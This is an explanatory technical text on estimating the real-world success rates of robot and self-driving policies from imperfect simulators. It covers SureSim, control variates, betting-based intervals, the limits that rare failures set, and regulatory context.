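The new rules, numbered 185, cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The forum's vote did not by itself bring them into force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), a regulation takes effect on the date given in its text, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date. The forum adopted a companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on the same day. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its own vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

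A safety case concerns the risk a particular vehicle poses, and the vehicle's place in a ranking doesn't establish that risk. A manufacturer could include a high correlation between simulated and real results as part of the evidence that its simulator is credible. It would still have to show how large the simulator's errors are in the situations that matter, and whether they make the vehicle look safer than it is.

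The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report certain occurrences once vehicles are in service, and the UN framework includes monitoring after deployment. Only large-scale use can supply the millions of hours needed to measure very rare events directly, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

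## Correcting a biased proxy with real trials

A tester can use a small number of real trials to measure a proxy's error, then correct for that error in a large number of simulated trials. This gives an estimate of the real success rate, with a confidence interval, that can be more precise than an estimate from the real trials alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out the statistical method for any problem with a few accurate measurements and many easily produced predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robots under the name SureSim.

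### The SureSim estimate

SureSim estimates the average real score of one policy:

1. Draw many test environments at random from the conditions in which the policy will work. An environment is a full set-up, such as a particular object at a particular position.
2. Run the policy in a simulated copy of each one.
3. Pick a few of them at random and run the policy there on the real robot.
4. For each repeated trial, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average these differences.
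5. Add that average to the average simulated score.

If $y_i$ and $s_i$ are the real and simulated scores in the $n$ repeated environments, and $s'_j$ are the scores in $m$ others that the tester only simulates, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i)$$

The second term is called the rectifier. Here is an invented example with 50 repeated environments:

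| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 31 | 1 |
| **Real failure** | 7 | 11 |

The policy succeeds in 32 of 50 real trials (64%) and in 38 simulations of the same 50 environments (76%), so the rectifier is -12 points. If it also succeeds in 70% of 1,000 other simulated environments, the corrected estimate is 70% - 12 points, or 58%. This is lower than the 64% from the real trials because the 50 environments were easier than average, judging by the policy's simulated success rates of 76% in them and 70% in the other 1,000. The standard error falls from 6.8 points to 5.6.

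(This is the two-stage version. SureSim's main version averages all 1,050 simulated scores together, which gives 58.3% here and usually a narrower interval.)

The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes it less precise. If the simulator adds 30 points to every policy's score, then on average the first term is 30 points too high and the rectifier is 30 points too low, so the errors cancel.

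### Conditions for a valid interval

The interval that comes with the estimate is valid under three conditions:

- The environments are independent random draws from the deployment distribution, and the ones to repeat are a random subset.
- Each real trial has a simulated partner in a copy of the same environment.
- The scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1.

The original method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Badithela and colleagues wanted one that holds for any number of trials, so they used an interval based on betting. For each candidate value of the true average, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten. The method discards every value against which the gambler reaches that tenfold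 gain, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. The method needs the limits on the scores so that the gambler can't lose more than the whole stake.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated objects from a public repository. For one policy, simulated scores averaged 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on the repository objects. This difference of nearly five points enters the estimate directly, and it improves the estimate only if the repository objects represent the deployment conditions better than the real objects do.

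### Agreement trial by trial

How much a simulator helps depends on the trial-level correlation, which measures whether one policy's real and simulated trials tend to succeed in the same environments. *GigaWorld-1* and most other papers report the correlation across policies, which can't replace the trial-level one. A simulator that got every success rate right would still save no real trials if the environments where a policy failed in simulation were unrelated to those where it failed in reality.

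Computing the trial-level correlation requires the real and proxy outcomes for every pair of trials. *PiL-World* (2026), for example, produces suitable pairs by starting each real attempt and its generated counterpart from the same camera observation.

Let $r$ now be the trial-level correlation, and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores. With unlimited simulation, only the rectifier is uncertain, and the variance of the estimate is

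$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2r\sigma_y\sigma_s}{n}$$

compared with $\sigma_y^2/n$ for real trials alone. The tester can do better by multiplying all the simulated scores by a weight. The best weight is $r\sigma_y/\sigma_s$, which lowers the variance to $(1-r^2)\sigma_y^2/n$, a reduction of $r^2$. SureSim uses a weight of 1, so its reduction is smaller:

$$r^2 - \left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_y} - r\right)^2$$

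If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this comes to $2r - 1$:

| Trial-level correlation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reduction, best weight | 4% | 25% | 49% | 81% |
| Variance reduction, weight of 1 | -60% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

In this case, the unweighted correction gives a worse estimate than real trials alone when the correlation is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) therefore uses the data to choose how much weight to give the simulator. A weight of zero ignores the simulator, so a well-chosen weight should give an estimate no worse than one from real trials alone.

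Even a perfect simulator can fail this test. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time from half of the starting positions and 20% from the rest, and the simulator matches these probabilities exactly. With one simulated run per position, the trial-level correlation is only 0.36, because chance decides many of the real and simulated outcomes, and the unweighted correction raises the variance by 28%. Averaging many simulated runs from each position raises the correlation to 0.6, and the correction then lowers the variance by 36%. No simulator could do better here, because the remaining variance comes from chance in the real trials. Badithela and colleagues averaged their simulated scores over 20 slightly shifted copies of each real starting position.

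### SureSim's experiments

The team tested two policies on a Franka arm, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. One was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise. They trained it only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a generalist policy fine-tuned on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials, and the results are averages over 100 random selections of those trials:

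| | Diffusion policy | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same trials | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Trial-level correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | -0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

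(The paper's text gives the diffusion policy's correlation as 0.72. Each of that policy's "trials" is one object, averaged over five rollouts, so 60 trials are 300 rollouts.)

For the diffusion policy, the variance of the differences is 48% lower than that of the real scores. This reduction is almost exactly $r^2$, so a better weight would have gained little. It should cut the number of real trials needed by nearly half, but the interval only narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which is equivalent to cutting them by about a quarter. Much of the shortfall is probably because the interval is designed to be valid for small samples, so it has to allow for differences anywhere from -1 to 1, twice the range of a single score.

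In the last column, the simulator did not help, although its average was only five points off. The policy succeeded almost every time from those three positions, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulated failures did not match the real ones. The variance of the differences was twice that of the real scores. Adding the fourth position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation, raised the correlation to 0.59. Dividing the real trials equally among the four positions would therefore provide some of that benefit without a simulator.

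SureSim's saving of a quarter is useful but modest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts. With SureSim's saving, it would take about 75.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain with the same estimator in *Beyond Binary Success*. They tested two policies on picking up a letter-shaped block, with 1,000 simulated trials and three separate sets of 20 paired trials for each policy. For the policy π0.5, the three sets gave success rates of 55%, 75% and 75% from the real trials alone, and 66%, 70% and 71% after correction. A reference test of 300 real trials gave 65%.

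The published counts don't support such a large improvement. The real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5, which makes the trial-level correlation about 0.32. The variance of the differences is 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes, so the unweighted correction should make the estimates more scattered. For π0 the correlation is about 0.48, and the correction should also scatter the estimates slightly more. Three sets are too few to measure scatter well, so the close agreement of the corrected estimates may be luck.

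### Sim2Val and control variates

Statisticians have long used the weighted version of this correction under the name of control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to driving. With the best weight, $n$ paired trials and $m$ extra simulated ones, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{m}{m+n}\,r^2\right)$$

The study used an internal Nvidia simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For 138 real drives through intersections, it compared the distance to the nearest vehicle in reality and in simulation, then added 781 drives that were only simulated. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. Across two measures and two kinds of road, the variance fell by between 69.5% and 82.9%.

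By the formula, even a perfectly correlated simulator would have reduced the variance at intersections by only 85%, so the number of simulated drives, not their quality, limited the reduction. Such a high correlation is probably much easier to get for distance to the nearest vehicle than for success at a manipulation task, because the other vehicles' positions come from the recording and largely determine that distance. The result also doesn't show that the simulator predicts crashes, because it concerns only this distance and not the crash rate.

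The method reduced variance far less for a walking robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 paired trials. The trial-level correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, so the variance was only 6% lower than with real trials alone. The paper equates this kind of gain with 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the trials used to train the model. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to about 6% more trials.

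Badithela and colleagues object that Sim2Val's intervals have no coverage guarantee for small samples, because the method estimates the weight and the variance from the same few pairs. On artificial data with 100 pairs, adding simulated data made its intervals too narrow to contain the true average as often as they should. This happened at high correlations and modest confidence levels. SureSim's intervals kept their stated coverage throughout. A tester who only wants a good estimate may prefer Sim2Val, but SureSim is safer when someone will rely on the interval.

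### Doing without matched pairs

Matching each real trial to a simulated copy can be laborious and is sometimes impossible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to predict the real score from a description of the scene. In one test, the team estimated the success rate of a block-stacking policy on a real arm. They trained the predictor on 5,000 simulated rollouts of a different policy, adapted it with 100 real rollouts, and applied it to photographs of 200 real starting positions from which no rollouts were run. The estimate's variance was consistently lower than with the 100 real rollouts alone.

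Data from other places and older policies can also train the predictor, but the correction has to come from trials of the current policy in the conditions where it will operate. For a driving policy moving from the United States to Germany, American results helped reduce the variance by 15% to 20%. For the latest of six versions of a policy, adding results from the earlier five brought the reduction to 38.4%, although that test used a simulator in place of the real world.

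*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to decide how an imaginary gambler should bet. Only the real results determine the payoffs, so the interval is valid with any simulators and doesn't require paired simulated and real trials. With at most 30 real trials, Chen and Weng's intervals were about 32% narrower than those of the methods they compared against. The comparison excludes SureSim, which they could apply to only one of their tasks.

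### The floor set by real trials

More simulation can't narrow SureSim's interval indefinitely. Once the simulated average is known almost exactly, the remaining uncertainty is in the rectifier, and only more real trials can reduce that uncertainty. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulated trials for π0 by reusing the same objects, but SureSim's main version had stopped improving by 5,000.

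This floor is a serious problem for rare failures. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100 paired trials have a 90% chance of containing no real failure. If the simulator shows no failures either, every difference is zero, and an interval based on the observed variance shrinks to a single point at a failure rate of zero, even though the simulator may be missing every failure. A valid interval keeps a nonzero width, but it can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. The 3/*n* rule gives the same limit for the real trials alone, so the thousands of simulated successes add almost no information.

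Running more real trials in dangerous situations would catch more failures, but the trials would no longer be random draws from normal use, so the tester would have to reweight them. Both methods estimate only averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

### Corrections for other policies

A correction measured on one policy may be badly wrong for another. On Pick Coke Can, SIMPLER underestimates the success rate of RT-1 (15%) by 21 points. Adding those 21 points to SIMPLER's nearly exact estimate for RT-1 (Converged) would give a success rate of 107%.

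A developer with several tested policies could instead fit a line that predicts real success rates from simulated ones, then use it on a new policy that has had no real trials. This works only if the new policy follows the same line. To test it on SIMPLER's published rates, one can leave out each policy in turn, fit the line to the other five, and predict the one left out:

| Task | *r* across policies | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, fitted line |
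|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 0.976 | 12.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Move Near | 0.855 | 15.7 points | 17.7 points |
| Open or close drawer | 0.915 | 14.7 points | 15.7 points |

The line helps on one task and makes the estimates slightly worse on the other two. Even on Coke Can, it predicts a success rate of 104% for RT-1 (Converged). Six policies are very few for fitting a line. A larger set might give better estimates, but few studies have one.

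Each proxy also needs its own line. In the DreamTrue experiment, Li and colleagues fitted lines that predict each world model's success rate from the true one. DreamTrue's line was $1.032x - 0.009$, so its success rates needed almost no correction. The line for Ctrl-World, the rival model, was $0.919x + 0.087$, which overstates a true rate of 10% by about 8 points and a true rate of 90% by only about 1. A model that turns about 9% of failures into successes and makes few mistakes in the other direction would produce this pattern.

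That line would be unreliable for correcting Ctrl-World's scores elsewhere, because even the direction of the model's bias changes between studies. Bardhan and colleagues, who scored three policies by partial progress, also found that Ctrl-World made tasks look easier. But *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that pretrained world models, including Ctrl-World, tended to underestimate policies in attempts of up to 40 seconds. Applying the DreamTrue line to those results would have lowered estimates that were already too low.
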